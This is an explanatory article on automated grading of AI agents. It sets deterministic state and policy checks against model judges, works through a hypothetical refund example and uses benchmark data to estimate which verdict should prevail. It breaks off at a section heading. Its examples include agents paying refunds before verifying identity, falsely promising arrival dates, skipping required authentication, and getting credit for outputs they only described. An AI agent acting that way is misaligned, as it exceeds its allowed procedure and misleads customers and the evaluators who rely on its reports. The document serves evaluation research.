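# Deterministic checks and model judges in agent evaluation, and which verdict should prevail

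## What does it mean for one grader to outrank another?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools such as a booking system or a code interpreter and acting on the results. Developers test an agent on sample tasks before releasing it and whenever they change it, and they usually automate the grading. Some automatic graders are ordinary code, which might compare the database at the end of a run with the one a correct run would leave behind. Others are language models that read a record of what the agent did and return a verdict. Many evaluations apply both to the same run, and sometimes the code fails a run that the model approves, or the other way round. The final grade then depends on a precedence rule, which determines which verdict stands.

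### Tasks, runs and graders

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Claude developer Anthropic, defines the basic terms. A task is one test, which specifies what the agent receives and what counts as success. A trial, or run, is one attempt at a task, and developers make several because an agent's behaviour varies between attempts. The transcript is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

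The gap between the two can be wide. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Veris AI, had a simulated customer telephone fourteen voice agents about utility bills. The simulated customer could hear the agent but not see its tool calls, and it declared its goal met on 2,072 calls. A language-model verifier that also read the tool results failed 1,122 of those calls. A caller who hears that a payment is recorded cannot know whether any tool recorded the right amount.

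A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of a run, and Anthropic distinguishes three types. Code-based graders match strings, run software tests, inspect the final state or check that the agent called certain tools with certain parameters. They are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject valid answers that depart from the expected pattern, and they are poor at judging nuance. Model-based graders score a run against a rubric, or compare it with a reference answer or another run. They can assess open-ended work, but they cost more, their verdicts can vary, and they need to be calibrated against human judgment. Human graders, from domain experts to crowd workers, set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive. Anthropic recommends using deterministic graders where possible, model graders where necessary or where extra flexibility helps, and human graders judiciously,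 as further validation.

Evaluators who grade with code still need people to check some of its verdicts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are ten governments and blocs, advises validating any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance mainly covers tests simpler than agent runs, but the advice applies to agent runs too, since code can misgrade a run just as a model can.

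A deterministic check is code that returns the same verdict every time it grades the same run. A state check is a deterministic check of the outcome, comparing the final environment with the state the task requires. A policy check is a deterministic check that the agent kept a stated rule. A model judge is a language model that reads a run or its results and returns a verdict or score. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that retrieve documents, probe the environment or delegate a sub-check before they reach a verdict. Such a judge may run plenty of code, but it is still a model judge if a model weighs the findings and forms the verdict.

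### One refund, four runs

Anthropic's guide includes a sample evaluation for a support agent that handles a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation, the support ticket must end with the status "resolved", and a model judge scores qualities such as empathy and clarity. The running example here is a simplified version. A customer asks for $60 back, and the same identity requirement and $100 limit apply. The state check tests for a $60 refund and a ticket marked "resolved". The policy check tests whether the agent verified identity before the refund and kept the amount within the limit. The judge reads the transcript and decides whether the agent dealt with the customer properly and truthfully.

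In Run A, the agent verifies the customer, pays the refund, marks the ticket "resolved" and accurately describes what it did. Every grader correctly passes the run.

In Run B the agent pays first and verifies afterwards. The customer is genuine, so the database ends in the same state as in Run A and the state check passes, but the policy check fails. The judge passes the run because the conversation is courteous and includes every required step. It is also easy to write a check that ignores order. Anthropic's sample lists the required tool calls but doesn't specify their order, so Run B would pass if the list were read literally.

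Benchmark designers have recognised this kind of run for some time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades simulated shop and airline agents partly by comparing the final database with the single correct one. The paper notes that a passing grade may be necessary but not sufficient, because an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a banking case in which two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised transaction, but only one gives the customer a notice that US banking rules require. The dispute records are identical, so a final-state check accepts both.

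In Run C the agent does everything in the right order and leaves the right database state, but it tells the customer that the money will arrive tomorrow, although the policy it has just looked up gives five to ten working days. The state check and the policy check both pass. The judge compares the promise with the tool result and fails the run. *τ-bench* can search the agent's messages for required facts, such as a refund amount, but that search cannot catch a false statement made alongside them. *τ-bench* also leaves these communication checks out of its main reward in most tasks, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which builds on the same style of evaluation.

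Run D is correct. The agent verifies, pays, tells the truth and sets the ticket to "closed", which the company's system accepts as a status for a settled case. The state check requires the exact word "resolved", so it fails the run, while the judge approves it. This also happens in real benchmarks. Anthropic reports that CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, penalised an answer of "96.12" because its grading expected "96.124991…".

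### Four combinations and two kinds of override

Suppose the deterministic checks count together as a fail if either one fails. With the judge's verdict alongside, there are four possible combinations.

| Deterministic checks | Model judge | Where the runs fall | If the checks prevail | If the judge prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Run A | Pass | Pass |
| Pass | Fail | Run C | Pass (upward override of the judge) | Fail (downward override of the checks) |
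| Fail | Pass | Runs B and D | Fail (downward override of the judge) | Pass (upward override of the checks) |
| Fail | Fail | None of the four | Fail | Fail |

An upward override changes another grader's fail to a pass, and a downward override changes a pass to a fail. A designer can let a grader make downward overrides but not upward ones, so the claim that checks outrank judges is incomplete unless it specifies a direction.

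Runs B and D are the difficult cases because they fall in the same row of the table, with the same pair of verdicts, but deserve opposite grades. If the checks always prevail, both runs fail, although Run D should pass. If the judge always prevails, both runs pass, even though the agent in Run B hands out money before it knows who is asking. A rule based only on the two verdicts can't grade both runs correctly, so it must also use other information, such as which check failed or what evidence the judge can cite.

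The graders can also be wrong in the rows where they agree. If the policy check had ignored order, Run B would have been in the top row beside Run A. Meyer and colleagues compared a code verifier with two model verifiers on 744 checks and found agreement of about 99%, which they describe as consistency between two fallible methods rather than accuracy.

### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a failed run graded as a success, and a false fail is a successful run graded as a failure. Run D is a false fail under its state check, and run B is a false pass under its judge. Yu and colleagues use "false-pass" more narrowly, for a run that passes their outcome check but fails their process checks. Their term compares one grader with another within the benchmark, while the general sense compares a grade with whether the run actually succeeded. They caution that a false-pass is not a finding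 that anyone broke the law.

Finding out that truth usually means asking people. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded fails into genuine agent failures, evaluator false negatives (the class of Run D), broken tasks, and cases too unclear to settle. Two language models independently labelled 150 runs under the same written instructions. They disagreed about the verdict or the category on 74 runs, all of which went to human review. Broken tasks need separate treatment in any score. If the task was impossible or the grader was faulty, it can be sensible to void the run and count it as neither a pass nor a fail.

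Two ratios summarise a grader's errors. Precision is the share of the runs it passes that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that it passes. Suppose 12 of 20 runs really succeeded. A strict check passes 9 of those 12 and 1 failed run, so it makes three false fails and one false pass. Its precision is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and its recall is 9 out of 12, or 75%. A lenient judge passes all 12 successful runs and 4 failed ones, so its precision is 12 out of 16, or 75%, and its recall is 100%.

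If a fail from either grader fails the run, the final list of passes holds the 9 good runs that the check let through and at most 1 bad one. If a pass from either grader passes the run, all 12 good runs pass, together with 4 or 5 bad ones. Downward overrides can only remove passes, so they never add a false pass or correct a false fail, and the reverse is true of upward overrides. Which is better depends on how harmful each mistake is, and passing an agent that paid a stranger $60 is not the same sort of mistake as failing one for writing "closed".

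These figures are invented, but the pattern has some support in real evaluations. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compared graders with expert verdicts on web tasks, found that rule-based grading tends to reject many valid runs. In *OpenComputer* (2026), however, coded verifiers matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge matched them on 95.

### Repeatable, correct and authoritative

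A repeatable check is not necessarily correct, and a correct check does not necessarily have authority. People who argue for giving code the final verdict often conflate these three properties.

Code's clearest advantage over a model judge is repeatability, because a deterministic check gives the same verdict every time it is applied to the same stored run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each on 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and on one question 56% did. Setting the model's randomness to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. The models are old, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers close in quality, so other judges may be much more consistent on clearer cases.

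But the state check in Run D will return the same wrong verdict every time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare this kind of stability to that of a thermometer stuck on one reading. They tested seven model judges on whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit left the substance of a claim alone, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit altered the substance. Making a judge more consistent, for example by taking the majority of many repeated verdicts, therefore does not by itself make it correct.

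Authority is separate from accuracy, because it comes from whoever designs the score. A correct check has no authority if, for example, a benchmark runs it to assess communication but leaves the result out of the main reward. Faulty graders can also determine the official score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%, after Anthropic had fixed grading and task faults and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold, the software that runs it as an agent. Because the scaffold also changed, nobody can attribute the whole difference to the graders, but the faulty grades were official until somebody examined them.

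Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, treats authority as a matter of its own and writes it down as a formula. In his system one model proposes edits to a prompt, mechanical checks examine each edit, and another model, the Teacher, grades it. Let M be 1 if the checks pass and T be 1 if the Teacher approves. The system applies an edit only if

M ∧ T = 1,

where ∧ means "and". Wahi's gloss is that a mechanical rejection overrides a Teacher's approval, "never the reverse". The formula itself is symmetrical, though: the Teacher can also block an edit that the checks have passed. Both graders hold a downward override and neither holds an upward one. What Wahi takes away from the judge is the power to rescue.

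A check with this kind of veto can also act as a gate, meaning it must pass before any other score counts. The obvious candidates are hard invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every run whatever the task, such as the ban on paying a refund before verification. Passing a gate proves little about the rest of the run. In Meyer and colleagues' benchmark, the check on access before verification passed on 99.0% of graded calls, while the required account changes were right on only 54.8%. An agent that never verifies anyone can pass that check by not accessing the account.

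Practical guidance mostly covers which grader to build, and gives less attention to what to do when two graders disagree. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses code as the primary evaluator and a model judge only for two subjective goals, so the two seldom grade the same thing. For complex tasks where an agent may take an unexpected but correct path, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against enforcing a fixed sequence of tool calls and suggests a looser check on results, such as a model judge. Anthropic's guide prefers deterministic graders, but this too is advice about which grader to choose. It allows a score to require every grader to pass, to add up weighted marks against a threshold, or to combine the two methods. With a weighted total, a high mark from the judge can lift a run over the threshold despite a failed deterministic check, so a team can let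 its judge turn a fail into a pass without ever having decided to.

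## Which requirements can a deterministic check settle, and which need a judge?

Which verdict should prevail matters only when a deterministic check and a model judge can both assess the same requirement, and many requirements can be assessed by only one of them. A check can confirm that $60 left the company's account, but not whether the agent explained the delay clearly. The requirements a check can settle depend on the evidence it reads, which may be what the agent produced, the state of the environment or the record of tool calls.

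### What each kind of check reads

An executable test runs something the agent produced and compares the result with an expected one. In SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, the agent must fix a reported fault in an existing program, and two groups of tests grade the fix. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the fix and must succeed after it, as evidence that the fault is gone. Pass-to-pass tests succeeded before the fix and must still succeed, as evidence that it broke nothing they cover. Both groups check only behaviour, and only on selected inputs, so a patch could pass even if it hard-codes the right answers for those inputs or nobody else could maintain it. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, uses executable tests beyond bug fixing, running programs, models and data pipelines built by agents against tests the agents never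 saw.

A state check tests only the state the agent leaves behind. In τ-bench, the reference is the database that the correct actions would have produced, and Yao and colleagues wrote the simulated customer's instructions so that only this database is correct. Code can therefore test whether the final database matches the reference, and the effort goes into preparing that reference. The successor, τ²-bench, compares both the final database and the agent's communication with human-written annotations for each task. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) counts 1,145 such criteria across the 93 tasks in its sample.

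Comparing the whole database also catches damage that nobody thought to list. The narrower state check in the refund example would pass an agent that handled the refund and the ticket correctly but also deleted another customer's order. Neither check can detect a change that the agent made and then reversed. They also cannot distinguish Run A from Run B, where the agent paid before verifying, because the fields they compare do not record the order of events.

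Policy checks can verify the order of an agent's actions because they read the sequence of tool calls, with their arguments and results. Sharma and colleagues built AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions, and several of its rule categories suit code well. Some rules require one step before another, such as verifying identity before changing an account, and others forbid one particular call from following another. Argument rules limit what a call may contain. For example, a reservation number must be text, and a payment method must already be in the customer's profile. The payment rule also shows how permission checks work, since the code has to look up whether this customer may use this card.

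Checks on the order of tool calls are easy to write too narrowly. Suppose a rule forbids a refund after a failed identity check. Code that compares only consecutive calls would miss the breach if the agent looked up the weather between the failed check and the refund, so the code has to search the whole history before the refund. An order check can also pass when the caller has proved nothing. For example, a caller might give only a name, and the agent might copy the date of birth from the customer's file into the verification call. Verification would then succeed before the refund, and the check would pass. To catch this, a grader must establish where the date came from. Code can search the caller's messages for it, but may miss it because people write dates in many ways.

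Hard invariants can draw on either kind of evidence. Take the condition that no record outside the request may change. If D₀ is the database before the run and D₁ the database after it, the check is

changed(D₀, D₁) ⊆ allowed(task),

where ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. Code finds the changed records by comparing the two databases, but a person has to list the allowed ones. For the refund these would include the payment, the ticket and probably an activity log. An author who forgets the log will fail every run, good or bad. The condition also says nothing about privacy, because reading a stranger's file changes no record, and a check for that would need the tool calls instead. Invariants need not involve databases at all. In a machining task from *Agents' Last Exam*, a cutting tool's path must not collide with anything, and a collision scores zero however closely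 the finished part matches the target.

### From a written rule to a predicate

A single sentence in a policy can contain different kinds of requirements. Suppose the refund desk's policy reads, "Before paying a refund, verify the customer's identity and get their clear agreement to the amount, which must not exceed $100."

| Requirement | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verified before payment | Order and results of the tool calls | Code |
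| Amount of $100 or less | The amount in the refund call | Code |
| Clear agreement to the amount | What the customer wrote | Model judge, once code has found the messages |

The first two rows can become a single predicate, a statement that is either true or false of a given run. Number the tool calls in the order in which the agent made them. The run satisfies the predicate if, for every successful refund call i,

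amount(i) ≤ 100, and there is an earlier call j < i with verified(j) and customer(j) = customer(i).

In Run A the verification is call 1 and the refund is call 2, so the predicate is true. In Run B the refund is call 1, so there is no earlier call and the predicate is false. verified(j) tests the call's result because a failed verification also appears in the record. The customers must match so that an agent can't pass the check by verifying one person and paying another. A run with no refund also satisfies the predicate, so a state check is still needed to confirm that the customer received the money.

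Writing even this much code requires interpreting the sentence. An agent that pays two refunds of $75 satisfies the predicate because each call is under the limit, but if the company meant $100 per request, the code should add the payments together. The sentence doesn't specify which is right, or whether failed attempts count. If the agent tries to pay before verification and the payment system blocks it, the predicate ignores the attempt because the call failed. AgentPex would record a minor violation, since its scale separates breaches that succeeded from those that the agent corrected or the system caught.

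Agreement is harder to encode. A customer might write "yes", "go ahead" or "$60 sounds fair". A search for the word "yes" would reject the last two and accept "yes, but you charged me $80". Sharma and colleagues give recognizing equivalent ways of saying yes as an example of a task that needs semantic judgment. Code can still extract the customer's messages between the agent's offer and the refund, fail the run if there are none, and otherwise pass them to a judge that decides only whether the customer agreed to $60. The company could also remove the need for a judge by adding a confirmation button that stores the accepted amount in the database, although the record would show only that the customer pressed it.

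### How benchmarks divide the work

*Agents' Last Exam* states the firmest rule on when to use deterministic checks. If a deliverable can be reduced to bytes, fields, geometry, the state of a simulated world or the behaviour of a program, the scoring code must use those signals. Reviewers reject a task if its only proposed grading is to ask a model whether the result looks correct, and the task's engineers must then find something checkable or drop the task.

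Under this rule, code can settle more requirements than one might expect. For a cybersecurity puzzle, the scorer compares a cryptographic hash of the answer with the expected hash. For financial filings, it checks whether each extracted figure is within a set tolerance of a reference value. For some interactive systems, it replays a fixed series of inputs and checks the resulting state. In a radiology task, the agent chooses between two readers' markings of a chest X-ray, and code measures how much the chosen box overlaps a reference box. The overlap must be at least 0.50, meaning that the boxes share at least half of the total area they cover. Someone had to judge that 0.50 was close enough, but they did so once, before any agent ran, and anyone can inspect the threshold.

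Sun and colleagues give three reasons for preferring code over model judges. Judge models change between releases, which could alter the ranking of agents without anyone noticing. General questions about whether something looks right are too imprecise to separate nearly correct work from correct work. Anyone with the saved results can rerun code without paying for a model. Only the second reason concerns accuracy, while the others concern repeatability and cost. An evaluator could avoid changes in the judge by keeping the same version for as long as its supplier offers it.

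When a task has no coded reference, as with rendered scenes or music projects, the benchmark uses a model to answer narrow yes/no questions and code to combine the answers. Some questions are very concrete. To check whether a game was built with particular software, for example, the judge is told to look for an orange, sun-like circle in the corner of the window. Others leave more to the judge, such as whether a texture's placement is "correct enough to pass". Sun and colleagues argue that this wording makes the judge's task a same-or-different comparison against a fixed reference. That is only partly convincing, because the model still decides what counts as enough, whereas the X-ray task uses a published number as the threshold.

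Among the benchmark's publicly released task workflows, 93.2% use code-based grading and 6.8% use a model judge. The assignment rule had already removed or reshaped tasks that didn't fit, so these figures don't show that code can grade 93.2% of professional work. For example, the paper considers designing a role-playing game with monsters an unsuitable task and prefers reproducing an existing game, because code can compare the maps and characters with the original. This makes grading far more reliable, but the agent no longer has to design anything. A strict assignment rule can therefore change what a benchmark measures.

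*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow "skills", documents that set out how to do a type of task, with which tools and within what limits. Similarly, a skill scraped from public repositories could enter the benchmark only if a rule-based check could verify at least one of its requirements. The agent first receives only the skill's name and a short description, and must open the full document itself. Each task has its own list of scored requirements, some for steps the skill prescribes and others for actions it forbids. Code checks whether the agent opened the document. For the remaining requirements, the benchmark uses a judge only where no reliable rule can be written in code.

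Han and colleagues also explain which parts of a run the code should search. Their early text patterns searched everything in the run and sometimes matched filenames that the agent had only mentioned. An agent that wrote "next I'll run validate.py" could get credit for running it. The patterns now search only the structured fields of tool calls, such as the command that the agent issued. Their model judges also credited agents that described an output but never produced it, so a judge of an output now receives only the output, without the record of the run.

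This judge answers one yes/no question at a time and gives a reason of at most 25 words. It grades every item twice, with one further decision if the two answers differ, but its results are still not repeatable. When Han and colleagues rescored 83 stored runs three times with the same judge and instructions, only about half of the variation in the combined score came from differences between the runs. The judge accounted for the rest, because the agents' work was unchanged and the check for whether the agent opened the skill is deterministic. The scores disagreed most on middling runs and least on clear successes and failures, and the ranking of models barely changed. Narrow questions with controlled evidence may be good enough to compare models, but a single verdict on a borderline run is less trustworthy.

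Sharma and colleagues, who designed AgentPex, propose that a framework should separate rules that a machine can check strictly, such as whether data has the required format, from those that need semantic judgment, such as whether a comment is subjective. It would then send each kind to the appropriate mechanism. AgentPex doesn't yet do this. In the version they tested, model judges evaluate both kinds, including some checks that code could do with almost no compute and the same result every time, such as comparing an argument's type with the tool's specification.

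### How many completions does policy remove?

Some benchmarks require agents to follow policies as well as complete tasks. ST-WebAgentBench, which tests agents on websites, counts a completed task only if the agent broke no policy. SOPBench tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures. Han and colleagues, in their comparison of benchmarks, report that it has 663 tasks and scores whether the agent takes the required steps and avoids prohibited actions during the run.

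Counting a run as successful only if it has no procedural violations can remove most of an agent's apparent successes. Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex to examine 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had earned full reward on τ²-bench. AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%), so only 10 would still count as successes.

That figure should be interpreted cautiously, since model judges found the violations and the rules vary greatly in importance. In a manual check of 13 violations flagged by one of the tool's evaluators, none was a false alarm, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. AgentPex also compares each run with a plan that a model predicted from the task. In one airline run, the agent cancelled the right two bookings but did not look them up again afterwards, and the tool recorded a departure from the plan. Checking again would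 be prudent, but a predicted step is weaker grounds for failing a run than a rule the company wrote down.

The most common violation was trivial compared with a missing identity check. The agent's instructions told it not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 128 of its 140 runs. This accounted for 449 of 723 recorded instances. OpenAI's o4-mini never broke that rule, but it skipped required authentication seven times, which neither of the other models did. A score that weights all violations equally would penalize combining messages with tool calls far more heavily than skipping authentication.

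Code could detect the first habit perfectly by checking whether a message contains both text and a tool call. How easily a rule can be checked is therefore a poor guide to whether breaking it should cancel a success. Sharma and colleagues ask how designers should distinguish mandatory instructions from advisory ones, and suggest writing the distinction into the policy itself. If the policy doesn't make that distinction, the share of completions that a policy check disqualifies depends as much on how the company wrote its instructions as on how the agent behaved.

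### Judges that run their own checks

When a model judge runs code or queries a database before reaching its verdict, parts of the process are deterministic. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe the process as a loop. At step t the judge has accumulated findings s(t), and a policy π uses them to choose an action a(t), such as a database query. The action returns an observation o(t), which an update rule u adds to the findings. When the checking ends at step T, a function g turns the findings into the verdict:

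verdict = g(s(T)).

The observation is deterministic if the action runs a fixed program on a frozen copy of the environment. A query for the refund amount in Run A will return $60 every time the judge repeats it, whereas a search of the live web may return different results. The model usually chooses the action, interprets the result and decides the final verdict, and each of these steps can vary or go wrong even when every observation is accurate.

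Run C, which falsely promises the money tomorrow, shows how. A judge will get the same text every time it looks up the refund policy, but it has to decide to look. On another attempt it might check only the amount, find $60 and pass the run. Once it has the policy, it must recognise that "tomorrow" contradicts five to ten working days and decide whether the error is serious enough to fail the run. A promise that the money would arrive "soon" would make that decision harder, even though the tool would return the same evidence.

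Even formal proof leaves room for interpretation. HERMES, one of the systems in the survey, grades mathematical reasoning with a translator and a theorem prover. The prover can settle whether a formal statement follows from its premises, but not whether the translator has faithfully expressed the original argument, so a valid proof of a mistranslated step would support the wrong verdict. In an earlier version of the survey, You and colleagues say that, in general, the judge interprets the signals from such tools in context before reaching its evaluation. In the later version, they warn that a judge may investigate the wrong claim or misread a tool's result and still give a verdict that appears well supported.

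Access to tools has not always made judges better. You et al. compared published and reproduced scores on three benchmarks in which a judge mostly has to pick the better of two responses. On JudgeBench, which uses pairs with an objectively correct choice, the best tool-using judge scored 66.7% and the best judge without tools 67.7%, while the other tool-using judges scored between 44.8% and 51.9%. On RM-Bench, the best tool-using judge scored 83.7%, against 73.9% for the best judge without tools. Most of these judges were small models of seven or eight billion parameters, and they had no database to inspect, only a fixed pair of texts. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a judge would do if it could query the final state of an agent's run, which is where tools ought to help most.

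A designer can also give the model less discretion. Some judges in the survey follow a prescribed sequence of checks, and others combine partial results by formula. If the refund judge must query the payment record in every run, and code compares the amount with $60, that part of the verdict is an ordinary state check and can have the same authority. The model then judges only the promise about tomorrow.

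## How often is each grader wrong, and which should be believed when they disagree?

When a check fails a run and the judge passes it, as with Runs B and D of the refund example, the verdict that should prevail depends on how many such runs usually turn out to be successes like Run D. If only one in twenty does, the check should prevail, and if nineteen in twenty do, the judge should. That share depends on how often each grader is wrong, which researchers measure by having people grade the same runs.

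### Web tasks: equal accuracy, opposite mistakes

*AgentRewardBench* (April 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning to decide whether the agent had achieved its goal in each run. The study compared their decisions with those of the benchmarks' own coded rules and twelve model judges on 1,106 of the runs, and kept the rest for development.

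The coded rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. They were usually right when they passed a run, but they failed almost half of the runs that had succeeded. The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree (a text outline of a web page), had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. All twelve judges had lower precision and higher recall than the rules.

The published percentages are enough to work out how many runs each grader got wrong. The experts counted 295 of the 1,106 runs (about 27%) as successes. In the table, these are the good runs and the rest are the bad runs.

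| Grader | Good runs passed | Good runs failed | Bad runs passed | Bad runs failed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | 165 | 130 | 32 | 779 | 162 |
| GPT-4o judge | 245 | 50 | 106 | 705 | 156 |

The rules and the judge are almost equally accurate, at 85% and 86%, so overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. But four-fifths of the rules' mistakes are false fails, while two-thirds of the judge's are false passes.

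In one false fail, the agent was asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. It replied with a sentence naming Acadia National Park, but the rule accepted only the park's name alone. Rules did much better on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, where they recognised 91.9% of the successes and passed no bad runs. On WorkArena++, which has longer tasks in the same software, they recognised only 38.5%. The drop may be because longer tasks give the agent more chances to depart harmlessly from what the rule's author expected.

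The false fails also fell unevenly across the agents, enough to reverse the ranking of two of them. On WebArena, another of the five benchmarks, the experts put the success rate at 42.3% for GPT-4o and 33.3% for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. Under the rules, the rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, which put Qwen2.5-VL ahead.

The experts' verdicts also contain some error. When a second annotator graded one agent's WebArena runs, the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time, so small differences between graders mean little. The model judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were leading models in early 2025. Their successors may judge much better, while the coded rules stay the same until someone rewrites them.

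### Desktop tasks: why the check did better

*OpenComputer* (May 2026) tested a coded verifier and a model judge against human verdicts on tasks in 33 desktop applications. Both graders used the same checklist for each task. The verifier agreed with people on 113 of 120 runs, and the judge on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the verifier agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%.

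Much of the difference comes from the evidence each grader had. The verifier queried the application through its database, saved files or a programming interface. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the steps most likely to matter and examined screenshots of them. It could also request more screenshots. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed both words into one. The screenshot looks almost right, but the workbook shows that the second cell is empty. In another run, the deciding evidence was an error line in a terminal and a missing output file, and a screenshot may show neither.

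Grading by rule is often harder on WebArena, because the rules compare an agent's wording with one expected answer. Checking application state avoids that problem when a task specifies the result but not how to reach it. For example, whether an agent fills two cells with the keyboard or with a script, the verifier checks the same finished workbook.

The figure of 113 also partly reflects the choice of tasks. The developers excluded 17 tasks from the benchmark because code could not fully verify them. In a diagram, for example, code can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to establish whether it visibly connects the right two boxes. The comparison therefore measures the verifier's performance only on tasks suited to verification by code.

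Even on such tasks, a verifier can check the wrong place. One agent imported three photographs into darktable, a photo-editing program, then tagged and rated them as instructed. The verifier marked four of the ten criteria as failed because it searched for the tags in a database file where the program no longer kept them. The query returned an error, which the code counted as a fail. The verifiers agreed with people on 85.2% of the comparison runs before repairs of this kind and on 94.1% afterwards. The judge agreed with people on 79%, less often than even the unrepaired verifiers.

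To find such faults, the developers had an agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared each verifier's findings with a model evaluator's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. An automated pipeline attributed 76 of these disagreements (48%) to verifier errors and repaired 68. Before the repairs, someone who always believed the verifier in a dispute would have been right only about half the time. That proportion is approximate because the attribution was automated, and it covers disagreements in both directions. The proportion in the web data is nearly the same.

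### The chance that a disputed run succeeded

A run is disputed if the check fails it and the judge passes it. In the web study, the rules failed 130 successful runs and 779 unsuccessful ones. If the judge passes these runs at the same rates as the rest, it passes 83.1% of the successful ones (about 108) and 13.1% of the unsuccessful ones (about 102). Of the roughly 210 disputed runs, the judge would then be right on 51% and the check on 49%, so always believing either one would be about as accurate as choosing at random.

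The same calculation works for any pair of graders. It needs five rates:

- p is the share of all runs that really succeeded.
- b is the check's false-fail rate, the share of good runs that it fails.
- a is the check's false-pass rate, the share of bad runs that it passes.
- t is the share of good runs that the judge passes.
- f is the share of bad runs that the judge passes.

Among disputed runs, the odds of success are

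[p/(1−p)] × [b/(1−a)] × [t/f].

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, written in odds. The first factor is the odds of success before anyone has graded the run. The second adjusts them for the check's fail, and the third for the judge's pass. For the web runs, p is 26.7%, b is 44.1%, a is 3.9%, t is 83.1% and f is 13.1%, which gives

0.364 × 0.459 × 6.35 ≈ 1.06.

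Odds of 1.06 to 1 are a probability of about 51%, as before.

Stopping after the second factor gives odds of 0.167, or a 14% chance of success, so 86% of the rules' fails are correct. But the judge also fails most of those runs. When the judge passes a run that the rules fail, the rules are right 49% of the time, so the 86% figure is not a reason to let them prevail.

Pooling five benchmarks could hide large differences between them, so it is worth repeating the calculation for each.

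| Benchmark | Good runs | Check's false-fail rate (b) | Judge's false-pass rate (f) | Estimated chance that a disputed run succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 119 of 310 | 46% | 24% | 54% |
| VisualWebArena | 79 of 276 | 42% | 20% | 43% |
| WorkArena | 37 of 64 | 8% | 7% | 59% |
| WorkArena++ | 52 of 348 | 62% | 6% | 52% |
| AssistantBench | 8 of 108 | 88% | 2% | 76% |

When the graders disagree, they are fairly close to equally likely to be right on four of the five benchmarks. On AssistantBench, where agents answer questions by searching the live web, the judge is clearly more likely to be right, but that estimate is based on eight good runs. The WorkArena estimate is also fragile, since it implies only about five disputed runs.

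### How low must the false-fail rate be?

If the web rules had wrongly failed only 3% of the good runs and nothing else had changed, they would have failed about 9 good runs instead of 130. The judge would have passed about 7 of those, along with the same 102 bad runs, so the chance that a disputed run succeeded would have fallen from 51% to about 7%. In that case, the check's verdict should prevail when the check fails a run and the judge passes it. The check's false-pass rate has little effect on this kind of dispute, although it matters a great deal when the check passes a run. Doubling it from 4% to 8% would change the 51% by only about one percentage point.

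A false-fail rate has no fixed level at which it becomes low enough. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the check should prevail when

b < (1−a) × [(1−p)/p] × [f/t].

For the pooled web runs, the limit is about 42%, just below the actual rate of 44%. For WorkArena, it is about 6%. The rules there fail 8% of good runs, which is by far the lowest rate in the table but still above the limit, so a disputed run is slightly more likely to be good than bad. The limit is this low because more than half of all WorkArena runs succeeded and the judge rarely passed a bad one.

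The limit therefore becomes stricter as agents improve, because more of their runs are good. In OpenComputer's tests, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, completed 68.3% of the tasks. If p were 68.3% in the web example and b were 3%, about 30% of disputed runs would be good, compared with 7% at the original success rate. The check should still prevail, but it would be wrong in that 30% of disputes. A team that measured its check on a weak agent can't assume that the same precedence rule suits a strong one.

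False fails also become more likely when a run has to pass several checks. *OpenComputer* averages 6.9 checks per task. If seven checks each wrongly failed 3% of good runs, independently, together they would fail about 19% of good runs. In the original web example, that would raise the chance that a disputed run succeeded from 7% to about 32%.

Each check is therefore worth measuring separately. In the refund example, the test for identity verification before payment checks the order of two tool calls and might almost never fail a good run. The test for the exact word "resolved" fails every agent that correctly uses "closed". Combining them into one verdict treats the second test as if it were as reliable as the first.

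### How much is a judge's approval worth?

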